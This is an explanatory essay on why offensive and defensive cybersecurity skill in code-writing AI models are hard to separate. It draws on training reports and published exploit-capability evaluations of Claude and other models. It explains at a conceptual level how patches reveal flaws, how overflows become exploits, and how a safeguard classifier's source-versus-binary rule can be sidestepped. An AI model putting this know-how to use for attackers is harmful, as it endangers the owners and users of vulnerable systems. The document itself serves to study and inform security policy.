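# Dual-use knowledge in code-writing AI: why offensive and defensive cybersecurity skill cannot be cleanly separated

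## What dual use means, and what the claim of inseparability says

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that can be used to protect or to harm. Much of the knowledge in computer security is dual-use, because repairing a program and breaking into it both begin with finding its weaknesses. AI systems now do much of this work. A code model is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that reads, writes and runs software, either alone or as an agent working through a task in many steps.

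Suppose someone pastes a few hundred lines of code into such a model and asks it to find the flaw. The program's maintainer might send that request before a release, and an intruder who copied the code from a public website might send it too. The correct answer is the same for both. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a vetting scheme for security professionals, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". That request could lead to a repair or a break-in, and the word "my" doesn't prove that the user owns the code.

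Cases like this one are the basis for the claim that offensive and defensive skill in a code model cannot be cleanly separated. The strength of that claim depends on what "dual use" and "separated" mean.

### Two definitions of dual use

The older meaning comes from export control, the laws under which governments license the sale of sensitive goods abroad. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, traced the term to a 1993 discussion of weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's current regulation, summarised on its legal database EUR-Lex, covers items with both civil and military purposes, including software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730*, the opening part of the US export rules, describes a dual-use item as having both civil applications and terrorist, military or mass-destruction applications.

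Research ethics defines dual use differently. In *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, the dilemma arises when a single scientific effort has both beneficial and harmful applications and it is unclear how to prevent the harm without giving up the benefit. The paper counts any unethical or malicious application as misuse, "whether in civilian or military contexts". According to *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, usage has recently moved toward this second meaning as writers turned to dangers to civilians.

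The two definitions cover different things. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens mention a brain scanner designed to assess blast injuries in soldiers. It has civil and military uses, so it meets the export-law definition, but neither use harms anyone. Other cases meet only the beneficial-and-harmful definition. A criminal may break into a hospital's records and demand a ransom, using techniques that the hospital's own staff use to test their defences, and neither use is military. Much of the worry about code models concerns cases like this, so the claim of inseparability needs the beneficial-and-harmful definition. Export law has itself moved in that direction. The EU also requires authorisation for exports of surveillance software likely to serve internal repression, which need not be a military use.

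Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens argue that "dual-use" describes a range of applications, but people treat it as a moral judgment. Whether a use is right, they say, depends on who uses the thing, for what purpose and in which circumstances. Likewise, calling a code model dual-use does not settle whether its developer should release it, restrict it or do neither.

### Objects, skills and knowledge

Export law developed to control physical objects, such as centrifuges, which officials can stop at a port. A skill is an ability, such as being able to read unfamiliar code and notice where it doesn't check its input carefully enough. Nobody can confiscate a skill, but it spreads slowly among people because each person has to practise to acquire it. Knowledge is what people can write down or tell each other, such as how a type of attack works or which line of a program is faulty.

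Concern about dual use has moved from objects toward knowledge. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* illustrates the change with an influential 2004 US report on biotechnology. Earlier policy had tried to stop the spread of materials and equipment, but the report identified research itself as the source of danger. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* defines the problem in terms of knowledge, as one that faces anyone deciding whether to pursue a project that will probably create new scientific knowledge or spread what already exists.

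Knowledge is the hardest of the three to control. People can copy it with almost no effort, and the original stays where it was. Rules to control its spread therefore have to reach far. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, counts an oral briefing or a demonstration to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Harmless pieces of knowledge can also be combined. A textbook on computer memory and a public list of recent changes to a program are each innocent reading, but together they may lead a careful reader to the flaw that the changes repaired. Secrecy also fails when other people can rediscover what was kept secret, and anyone who has a program can find a flaw in it again.

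Unlike human skill, a code model's skill can be copied the way written knowledge can. It is stored in a file of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies the file has the skill at once, without years of practice. Developers of open-weight models publish this file for download so that people can use the models this way.

### The vocabulary of software security

A vulnerability is a fault in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. For example, a program might ask for a name, set aside memory for 64 characters and never check the length. A longer name would then overwrite neighbouring memory, a fault known as a buffer overflow. The patch, or repair, may be a single line that rejects names over the limit.

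Before writing the patch, a maintainer usually wants to confirm that the fault is real. A 200-character name that crashes the program is enough. Such an input is a proof of concept, which demonstrates the vulnerability but does not necessarily give anyone control. An exploit uses the vulnerability to achieve an unauthorised result. Here that would mean choosing the overflowing characters so that the program carries out the attacker's instructions instead of crashing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits as separate capabilities and points out that an attacker needs both.

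A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. Once they publish a patch, it becomes an N-day, which is still exploitable on any machine without the update. Penetration testing is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. That permission distinguishes the tester from a criminal, who may use the same exploits.

### How developers make a code model

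Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors. The text includes code, manuals and, unless the developer filters them out, published accounts of past attacks. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how the team turned a general model into a code model by continuing this process on trillions of tokens. About 600 billion of them came from whole software projects, so the model could learn how files depend on one another. To teach it to locate and repair bugs, the team also turned proposed changes on GitHub, the code-sharing site, into exercises. Each contained a description of a problem, the code before the change, and the edit that solved the problem.

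Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, and the training software rewards good results and makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can check the result. In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a task consists of a description, an environment in which the code runs, and two sets of tests. The first set fails until the model repairs the code. The second passes from the start and must keep passing, which catches repairs that break something else. The Qwen team produced about 800,000 checkable tasks, many by planting bugs in working software. They kept a bug only if it made existing tests fail and removing it made them pass again.

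What a model learns this way can carry over to other tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained an open-weight model on 1,700 programming tasks using only reinforcement learning. The model improved on five independent sets of tasks, three of which were released after the researchers had collected their training data. All the tasks tested ordinary programming and administration, so the experiment provides no evidence about attacks. The Qwen team, however, trained on recorded attempts and found that practice in one agent framework (the software that gives the model access to tools) carried over only weakly to others.

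Training in conduct usually comes late. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a documented recipe from Amazon, runs eight stages in sequence and puts learning from preference judgements last, because a model can game a judge's opinion more easily than a test. At this point developers also shape what the model will agree to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains toward a written statement of values that it calls a constitution, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials. As Chang and colleagues note, every later stage changes the same parameters as the earlier ones, but training in conduct aims at which abilities a model uses on request. A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one.

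### The claim in four premises

With these terms in hand, the claim of inseparability breaks down into four premises:

1. Attack and defence draw on overlapping skills.
2. General training in programming produces both.
3. Developers cannot remove the offensive part without losing defensive or general ability.
4. Intention and permission, which separate good use from bad, are not visible in the request.

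The conclusion depends on some of these premises more directly than others. It would fail if developers could remove offensive skill without losing much else, because they could then ship a model fit only for defence, and hidden intentions would matter much less. It would also fail if requests revealed intention and permission, because a model could then keep the full skill, help maintainers and refuse intruders. The overlap of the skills and their common origin in general training support the conclusion indirectly, as reasons to expect that removing offensive skill will damage other skills. Without the overlap, little would be lost by removing it, and if offensive skill came only from special security lessons, a developer could leave those lessons out.

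Developers have asserted versions of all four. On the overlap, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says that defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of identifying vulnerabilities, which lets an attacker exploit a weakness or a defender patch it first. This is the most favourable example available for the overlap, and neither statement establishes that everything an intruder does has a defensive counterpart.

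Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, says the model was not specifically trained for cyber tasks and attributes its security skill to general gains in capability. Anthropic gave the same explanation for its smaller model Sonnet 5, and both passages include the word "likely". These are a developer's inferences about its own training. They are valuable evidence, but a comparison of models trained with and without security material would be stronger.

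The support for the premise about removal is less direct. OpenAI holds that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse without severely impairing defensive uses. That claim is about complete prevention, and it covers every kind of safeguard, not just removing skills from a model. Someone could accept it and still think that a developer can remove much of the offensive skill with tolerable harm to defensive uses.

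The premise about requests covers both intent and permission, which do not always match. A penetration tester intends to break in but has permission, while an amateur who probes a bank's website to warn the bank means well but has no permission. OpenAI has published an example in which a user asks its model GPT-5.5 for a proof of concept and exploit for a publicly catalogued flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. By default, the system flags the request and refers the user to the vetting programme, or the model declines and offers defensive substitutes, such as a scanner that checks which version is installed. A tester with a signed contract gets the same refusal as a thief because the contract is not in the prompt.

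### "Not cleanly separable" and "not separable at all"

The claim that offensive and defensive skills are inseparable has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that no rule can usefully separate them, so a developer must either give everyone the whole skill or withhold it entirely. The weak version is only that they cannot be separated cleanly. Any rule will then let some attackers through and stop some defenders, but some rules cause far fewer of these errors than others.

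Anthropic's measurements count against the stronger version, because two models that were about equally good at finding faults differed in how well they exploited them. In one test, run with safeguards off, models searched open-source programs for memory faults and then built as much of an attack as they could. Opus 5 got at least as far as a crash on 79.4% of the targets and Mythos 5, the company's stronger model, did so on 80%, but Opus 5 built 4 complete exploits and Mythos 5 built 13. In a second test, the models started from known crashes in the Firefox browser, and Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5.

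The gap is one of degree, though. Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, produced only 22 exploits in the Firefox test and was also much weaker at finding faults, so the two skills improved together. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and judged it about as capable of attacking them as Mythos 5.

Anthropic draws an imperfect line between offensive and defensive use in its product. Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, for any user. A safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that monitors the traffic, blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies ship most commercial software. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. It concedes that some people have innocent reasons to examine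 a binary, and the classifier blocks them too. The rule can also let attackers through, because the source code of open-source software is public and an intruder can paste it in as easily as its maintainer can.

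## Why fixing a bug and exploiting it begin with the same work

The first premise is that attack and defence draw on overlapping skills. One way to see how far they overlap is to follow a single fault from the first crash report to the repair, and then follow an attacker working on the same fault.

### One missing check

A server might receive messages over a network, each starting with a number that gives the length of its content in bytes. The program sets aside 64 bytes of memory, reads the number and copies that many bytes into the space without checking that they fit. Most messages are short, so the program runs for years without trouble. Then a user reports a crash and attaches the message that caused it.

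The maintainer's work has five steps:

1. **Reproduce the crash.** The maintainer sends the message to a test copy of the program and watches it fail. A tool such as AddressSanitizer helps here, because it halts a program as soon as it touches memory outside its bounds and reports the line where that happened.
2. **Trace it to its cause.** The tool points to the line that copies, but the mistake lies earlier. Working backwards, the maintainer finds that the length comes straight from the message and that nothing on the way checks it.
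3. **State the exact condition.** The copy overruns whenever the declared length is greater than 64. The crash is a poorer guide than this rule, since a message declaring 65 bytes may overwrite one byte of unused padding and do no visible damage.
4. **Write the check.** A new line rejects any message that declares more than 64 bytes.
5. **Write a test.** The maintainer adds a 65-byte message to the project's automatic tests and requires the program to reject it. The old code fails this test and the new code passes. If someone deletes the check years later, the test will fail again.

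The test from the last step is already a proof of concept, because it triggers the fault on any copy of the program that lacks the repair. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used to treat its own tests as dangerous for this reason. The version of Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs* in the Firefox 149 source code, released in March 2026, told developers not to publish a test together with its patch: "Remember we don't want to 0-day ourselves!" They had to wait until the repaired browser had been out for four weeks.

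An attacker who wants to use the fault needs nearly all of the same steps, for different reasons:

| Step | What the maintainer gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the crash | Proof that the report is right, and something to rerun after the repair | Proof that a message from outside can reach the fault |
| Trace the cause | The place for the repair | Knowledge of which memory the message overwrites |
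| State the condition | The wording of the check | The range of messages that will work |
| Write the check | A closed fault | Nothing |
| Write the test | A guard against the fault's return | A starting point for an exploit |

Researchers were using this overlap before code models existed. *Localizing Patch Points From One Exploit* (Shen, Kolluri and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that takes a vulnerable program in binary form and one exploit against it, then looks for a place to make the repair. It found a valid place in about 88% of 43 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Huang and Lie (2017), in *Sound Patch Generation for Vulnerabilities*, automated writing the check itself for out-of-bounds faults such as the missing length check.

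### Where the two jobs part

So far the attacker can only crash the server. To take control of it, the attacker must use the overflowing bytes to overwrite something the program relies on, such as the stored address of the instruction it will run next.

Modern systems have several protections against exploitation. Compilers can place a secret value beside the 64-byte space and stop the program if that value changes. Operating systems load programs at unpredictable addresses, so the attacker doesn't know which address to target, and they block instructions from running in memory meant for data. Getting past these protections may take a second fault that leaks addresses and a good deal of specialised knowledge. The maintainer needs neither, because the one-line check fixes the fault however hard it was to exploit.

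The maintainer, by contrast, has to avoid breaking anything. Perhaps some older client programs send 80-byte messages for good reasons, and this has caused no trouble so far. Rejecting those messages would cut the clients off, so the better repair would be to enlarge the space.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a bug in PHP, a language for building websites. PHP's range() function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed when one endpoint was 9.9 and the other an empty list. A patch could check the endpoints just before the line that crashes and raise an error if either is not text. This would stop the crash and pass all the older tests, but it would also reject 9.9 paired with the text '0', which PHP deliberately accepts.

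Code models often write patches of this kind. Le and colleagues tested models on 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects. With Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 90.2% of the patches stopped the crash, but only 60.7% passed the tests that the projects' developers had written for the real fix. Some of the failures may be harmless, since those tests also enforce a project's own conventions. Still, stopping a known crash is easier for these models than producing the repair the developers wanted.

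The repair also has to reach users, a delay with no equivalent for the attacker. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* points out that companies often test a patch before installing it, and that many patches require downtime.

### Attacking the repair

To check a repair, the maintainer has to do the attacker's work again. Suppose the server stores the declared length as a number that can be negative. A message declaring a length of −1 passes the new check, since −1 is less than 64. But the copying routine may read the same bits as a very large positive number, and the program overflows as before. The 65-byte test does not detect this flaw, so someone has to attack the patched program to find it.

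*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) automates this with two AI agents. One writes a working attack on a known vulnerability, and the other patches the program until that attack fails. The first agent then looks for another way to exploit the same weakness in the patched program. The final patch must block every attack that worked. In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked its original attack.

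That figure is an upper bound on how often the new attack was really different, because the software did not check whether it was only a rewording of an earlier one. The finished patches are better evidence. The researchers tested them against a separate set of attacks they had written and kept from both agents. Patches from the full process blocked 84.7% of these on average, compared with 78.1% for patches written in a single pass. Most of the gain came from the repeated attacks. Showing the patching agent only one working attack made no statistically detectable difference.

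Human maintainers leave the same kind of gap. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could place files outside the intended folder, so in 2016 the maintainers added a check that each file's path begins with that folder's path. But if the intended folder was "target", the path of a neighbouring folder called "target_old" also passed the check, so files could still land there. The maintainers closed this gap more than nine years later.

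Fixing a bug thoroughly therefore takes some offensive skill, but a limited amount. The attacks in this experiment only had to produce the forbidden effect, such as a file in the wrong folder, without taking over a machine.

### Why a patch points to the flaw it closes

A patch for the server would add one line, which compares the declared length with 64. Anyone who reads that line learns which value the old program failed to check and what the limit should have been. Attackers look for such changes by comparing a program before and after an update, a practice called patch diffing. When a company publishes only compiled programs, attackers compare those instead, which is slower.

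Deriving exploits from patches is older than code models. *The Coming Era of AlphaHacking?* (2018), a survey of automated hacking and repair, describes a technique by David Brumley and colleagues that does this automatically. The survey adds that programmers often copy code from one project to another, and that a patch to one copy isn't always applied to the others. A repair in one program can then reveal an unpatched flaw in another whose maintainers don't know about it.

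In open-source software, the patch is often public well before anyone announces the vulnerability. In *PoCEvolve*, Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 26,803 catalogued vulnerabilities with patches on GitHub. For 97.1% of them, the patch was available before the vulnerability was officially published, by a median of 18 days. Only about 30% of the patches included test files, so most did not come with a ready-made proof of concept.

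Tran and colleagues gave language models vulnerable JavaScript packages and their patches, without any report describing the flaws. Their best configuration produced a working proof of concept, meaning code that triggers the flaw, in 85.3% of cases. Average costs ranged from about 3 to 25 US cents per vulnerability, depending on the set-up. The study covered only five common types of flaw in one programming language, so the success rate may be lower elsewhere. The tool was intended for defenders, who could use the proof of concept to check whether their own systems are affected, but an attacker could use the same tool to attack vulnerable systems.

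Mozilla has changed its rules for handling security bugs because of AI tools. Its *Security Bug Approval Process* says that disguising security patches used to be effective, but that these tools can now work out from the fix what causes most flaws and how to trigger them. The main protection now is to ship fixes as quickly as possible. Mozilla has also relaxed its rule on tests, and asks developers to hold back a test only when the flaw is unusually hard to work out from the patch or to trigger.

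Before publishing a fix for the most sensitive bugs, developers still fill in a form where they state how easily someone could deduce the problem from the patch and how likely the patch is to break something else.

### From patch to exploit in hours

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, published in June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far several Claude models could get toward an exploit from a patch alone. They used recent patches for Firefox and Windows and ran the public models with their safeguards turned off.

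The Firefox part used 18 patches to the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Each model worked in an isolated Linux environment with no internet access. It received the patch, Mozilla's severity rating, the component's name, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the maintainer's test from the patch because it would have revealed part of the answer.

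The evaluation scored proofs of concept and exploits separately. For a proof of concept, the model's input had to crash the old engine but not the repaired one, which showed that it had triggered the right bug. For an exploit, the model started from a successful crash and had to read a secret from a file that JavaScript code should never be able to reach.

The Windows part was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. For each of 21 patches to the kernel, the core of the operating system, the models received the compiled files from before and after the patch, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a list of the changed functions, and Microsoft's public notice. All the patches dated from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Here a proof of concept had to crash the whole machine, and an exploit had to give an ordinary user's account full control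 of the machine.

The table gives results for Mythos Preview, which was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and for the weaker Opus 4.8. The total time for the Windows exploits comes from SecurityWeek.

| | Firefox engine (18 patches) | Windows kernel (21 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: crashes | 14 | 18 |
| Time to first crash | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to last crash | About 3 hours | Within 6 hours |
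| Mythos Preview: full exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Time to last exploit | About 12 hours | Within 18 hours |
| Opus 4.8: crashes | 11 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8: full exploits | 2 | 0 |

The times are the fastest of three attempts on each vulnerability, so an attacker would have to run many attempts in parallel to match them. An attacker could afford this, since the eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or roughly $2,000 each.

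When the researchers gave three models 50 attempts at each of the 18 Firefox patches, Mythos Preview crashed the engine every time on 7 of them. Opus 4.8 and the older Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

Past attackers usually took longer. Xiao and colleagues cite an analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. They also mention Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw for which a public exploit took about two weeks, and the WannaCry attack of 2017, which came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. But WannaCry used a leaked exploit, so its timing is weak evidence of how long it takes to work backwards from a patch.

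The difference between the two stages matters most for the claim that fixing and exploiting a bug overlap. Opus 4.8 came close to Mythos Preview at finding and triggering the faults, which a maintainer also has to do, but fell far behind at turning crashes into control of the target. On Windows it built several parts of an exploit, including ways to read and write memory it should not have had access to, but could not combine them into a complete attack.

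The result is limited because the Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine on its own, and an attacker facing the full browser would usually have to break out of a further layer of isolation. The experiment also had no comparison group working without the patch, so it does not show how much of the speed came from having the patch.

### Failures that nobody has reported

The server example began with a crash report, as much ordinary debugging does, and the programmer works backwards from the failure. An attacker looking for a new flaw usually has no report. They have to imagine a message that no legitimate client would send, then find a place where the program would mishandle it. A programmer could be excellent at debugging from reports without ever having practised this kind of search, and their skills would then overlap less with an attacker's than the example suggests.

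An experiment supports this objection. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a piece of code, without telling them that the study was about security. Most had at least three years of professional programming experience. The code given to 66 of them accepted a number from the user without checking its range, an omission much like the server's. Only 14 noticed the problem. After a warning that the code contained a vulnerability, 7 more found it and 45 still did not.

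The other 80 reviewers read code that was open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command. Fifty-two of them found the flaw on the first reading. Reviewers were much better at recognising a textbook attack than at working one out for themselves.

Debugging, however, is only one part of defence, and other parts do look for failures that nobody has seen. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, which calls secure code review probably the most effective way to find security bugs early. Secure coding means looking for the same kinds of failure while writing the code. A programmer who treats every length supplied from outside as possibly false would have included the server's check from the start.

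Fuzzing needs even less imagination. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make it fail. One that altered the length field at random would probably expose the missing check quickly, whoever was running it. Someone would then have to trace the crash to its cause, after which the work would be the same as for a reported bug.

Work on known bugs can also reveal unknown ones. In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026), an AI agent tried to reproduce bugs that already had patches. Some of the inputs it produced also crashed the patched programs. Either the patch was incomplete or the agent had triggered a different bug nearby.

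Debugging and attack also differ partly because of where people direct their attention. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, ran a similar experiment with 150 reviewers and told some of them to look for security problems. One of the two planted flaws wrote users' passwords into a log file. Only 1 of the 33 reviewers who were not told to look for security problems found it, compared with 19 of the 41 who were. Across both flaws, asking for a security review raised the odds of detection about eightfold, and adding a checklist did not improve detection further. Many of these reviewers could evidently find such a flaw once they looked for it.

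These experiments tested people, so they give only indirect evidence about code models. If the obstacle is attention, it is a small one for a model, because any user can ask it to look for security faults. But the objection still holds if the obstacle is knowledge. In the first experiment, 45 of 66 reviewers missed the unchecked number even after the warning, and several of them said they lacked the knowledge or experience to spot it. Skill at repairing reported bugs does not guarantee skill at finding new ones, so attacking software overlaps more with security work than with everyday programming.

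## Whether ordinary programming training produces offensive skill

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was far better than its predecessors at breaking into software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to do this. They attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and said the same improvements made the model better at patching vulnerabilities.

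If that account is right, leaving security material out of training will not keep a model from gaining offensive skill, and every company that makes a model better at programming should expect it to get better at breaking into computer systems too.

### The tests behind the statement

Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview through two tests that Anthropic had already used on older models. In one, the model had to write working exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and that Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained control of a register in 29 more attempts. A register is a small storage slot in the processor that holds a value a program is working on, and an attacker who controls one is often close to controlling the program.

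The other test drew on OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts outside data, in about a thousand projects. The researchers graded the worst crash from each run on a five-point scale, from an ordinary crash up to full control over which instructions the program runs next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused at most about 275 crashes in the two lowest grades and one in the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two lowest grades and a handful in the third and fourth. It also took full control of ten fully patched programs.

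A model might do well on published flaws because it read about them in training, so Carlini and colleagues also had Mythos Preview look for zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a security vulnerability. The model was then left to read the code, run the program and check its guesses. It first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and separate copies then worked on different files. Finally, another copy reviewed the reports and threw out the trivial ones.

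One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can acknowledge a range of bytes, and OpenBSD checked that the end of this range was plausible but did not check the start. This was usually harmless, but an attacker could give a start about two billion positions away from the real data. At that distance, OpenBSD compares positions incorrectly and treats the same number as both before one point and after a later one. It then deletes the only record in a list, tries to attach a new record to the deleted one, and crashes. The thousand or so runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

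This is a missing range check, the same kind of omission that most reviewers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues overlooked. Finding it took close reading and careful arithmetic but no knowledge of how attackers take over machines, so it fits Anthropic's account well.

The exploits are harder to explain this way. Mythos Preview wrote an attack on FreeBSD, another operating system, that gave anyone on the network full control of the machine. The attack strung together 20 fragments of the system's own code to get around the rule against running instructions from memory meant for data. Few programmers ever use this technique, but security researchers have described it in public for years, and a model could have learned it from its pretraining text. "General training" in Anthropic's sense therefore means that nobody set out to teach the model to attack, though the training text may have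 included attack material.

Finding a flaw did not always lead to a working exploit, either. Mythos Preview found a memory fault in software that runs virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine) but could not exploit it.

### Two harder tests

Mythos Preview did so well on the older tests that they no longer measured much. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two new tests from academic researchers.

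Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built the first, ExploitBench, from 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and has to build an exploit that works with V8's protections switched on. The benchmark divides the work into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses, and software checks each step. Every model that Anthropic tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview built complete exploits for 21 of the 41, and no other model in the same set-up built any.

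In ExploitGym, the model gets a flaw along with an input that triggers it, and has two hours to use the flaw to run code it should not be able to run. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. These rates understate the models' skill, because many of the flaws cannot give an attacker that much control. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70% of the flaws can.

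ExploitBench also produced some evidence that Mythos Preview was not just repeating exploits it had read. The public exploits for one V8 flaw worked only some of the time. Lee and the author of one of those exploits had once discussed a more reliable approach but dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview used that approach successfully, and according to Lee there was no public information on this use of the technique.

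### What the AI Security Institute found

All of these tests involved Anthropic staff, but the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results from outside the company. The institute uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025 no model could complete any of its expert-level tasks, but Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

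Such tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion can take dozens of steps on several machines. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and, by the institute's estimate, would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

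Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part before reaching the industrial equipment. The institute later tested the version Anthropic had given to its partners in April. That version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it.

The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has got inside. It does not know how the model would do against a well-defended one.

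OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of security tests, which led some people to ask whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI found that some of the tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that others were so easy for both models that the scores bunched near the maximum. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5).

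So by June 2026 a second company had a model ahead of the trend, though by a smaller margin. One would expect this if offensive skill follows from general progress, but also if both companies had begun to train on security tasks.

### Reasons to doubt that the skill was unplanned

Outside testers can confirm what a model can do, but not how it learned to do it. For that, the public has to rely on Anthropic's account and some circumstantial evidence, part of which suggests the account is wrong.

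Breaking into software suits reinforcement learning because, as with programming, a computer can check the result. Models also have an enormous amount of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic already had the isolated environments in which its models practise programming. It also had attack exercises, because it tests every new model for dangerous skills, and it could have turned these into training tasks with little extra work.

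The pattern of improvement also gives reason to suspect that Mythos Preview's developer trained it for security. The model improved enormously on security, a good deal on programming, and less in most other areas. A larger model usually gets somewhat better at everything. When a model improves much more in one field than in others, it is usually because its developer trained it for that field.

None of this is direct evidence, and it would mean that Anthropic's statement was false or at least misleading. However, because the statement includes the word "explicitly", it is compatible with a fair amount of unplanned security training. Developers make programming exercises out of changes to real projects, as the Qwen team did, and some of those changes repair security flaws, so a model that practises on them gets some security training.

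### Opus 5 as a test case

The best available evidence on this dispute comes from Opus 5, a later model that Anthropic says it did not deliberately train on security tasks. Anthropic denied this more plainly than it did for Mythos Preview. Its report on Opus 5, called a system card, gives the model's results next to those for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

The comparison only requires the denial of security training to be true of Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 had received such training, a large improvement by Opus 5 without it would be even more striking.

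Anthropic ran these tests with its safeguards off, and the designs differ slightly from those in April:

- **ExploitBench.** Each model made ten attempts on each of the 41 V8 flaws, or 410 in all. In half of them, the software prompted the model to continue if it gave up early.
- **OSS-Fuzz.** Anthropic cut the test to about 830 entry points in 228 projects, all places where a crash was known to be possible. The model got no hints about where the flaws were. A score above zero means that it caused at least a crash, and the top score means that it took control of the program.
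- **Firefox.** The model received 50 groups of known crashes and made five attempts on each, for 250 in total. It had to work out which crashes were useful, then build an exploit that read a secret file and copied it elsewhere. The engine ran without the browser's outer layers of protection.

The last column of the table comes from the system card that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

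| | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: full exploits (410 attempts) | 0 | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |
| ExploitBench: average steps out of 16, with prompts to continue | 4.18 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 12.61 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a flaw found | – | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | – | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox: full exploits (250 attempts) | – | 22 | 131 | 221 | 245 |

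Opus 5 produced about fifty times as many full exploits as Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench and six times as many on Firefox, and it found flaws in twice the share of OSS-Fuzz targets. If Anthropic's description of the training is accurate, a model can learn to write exploits competently without being taught to. This makes the April statement about Mythos Preview much easier to believe.

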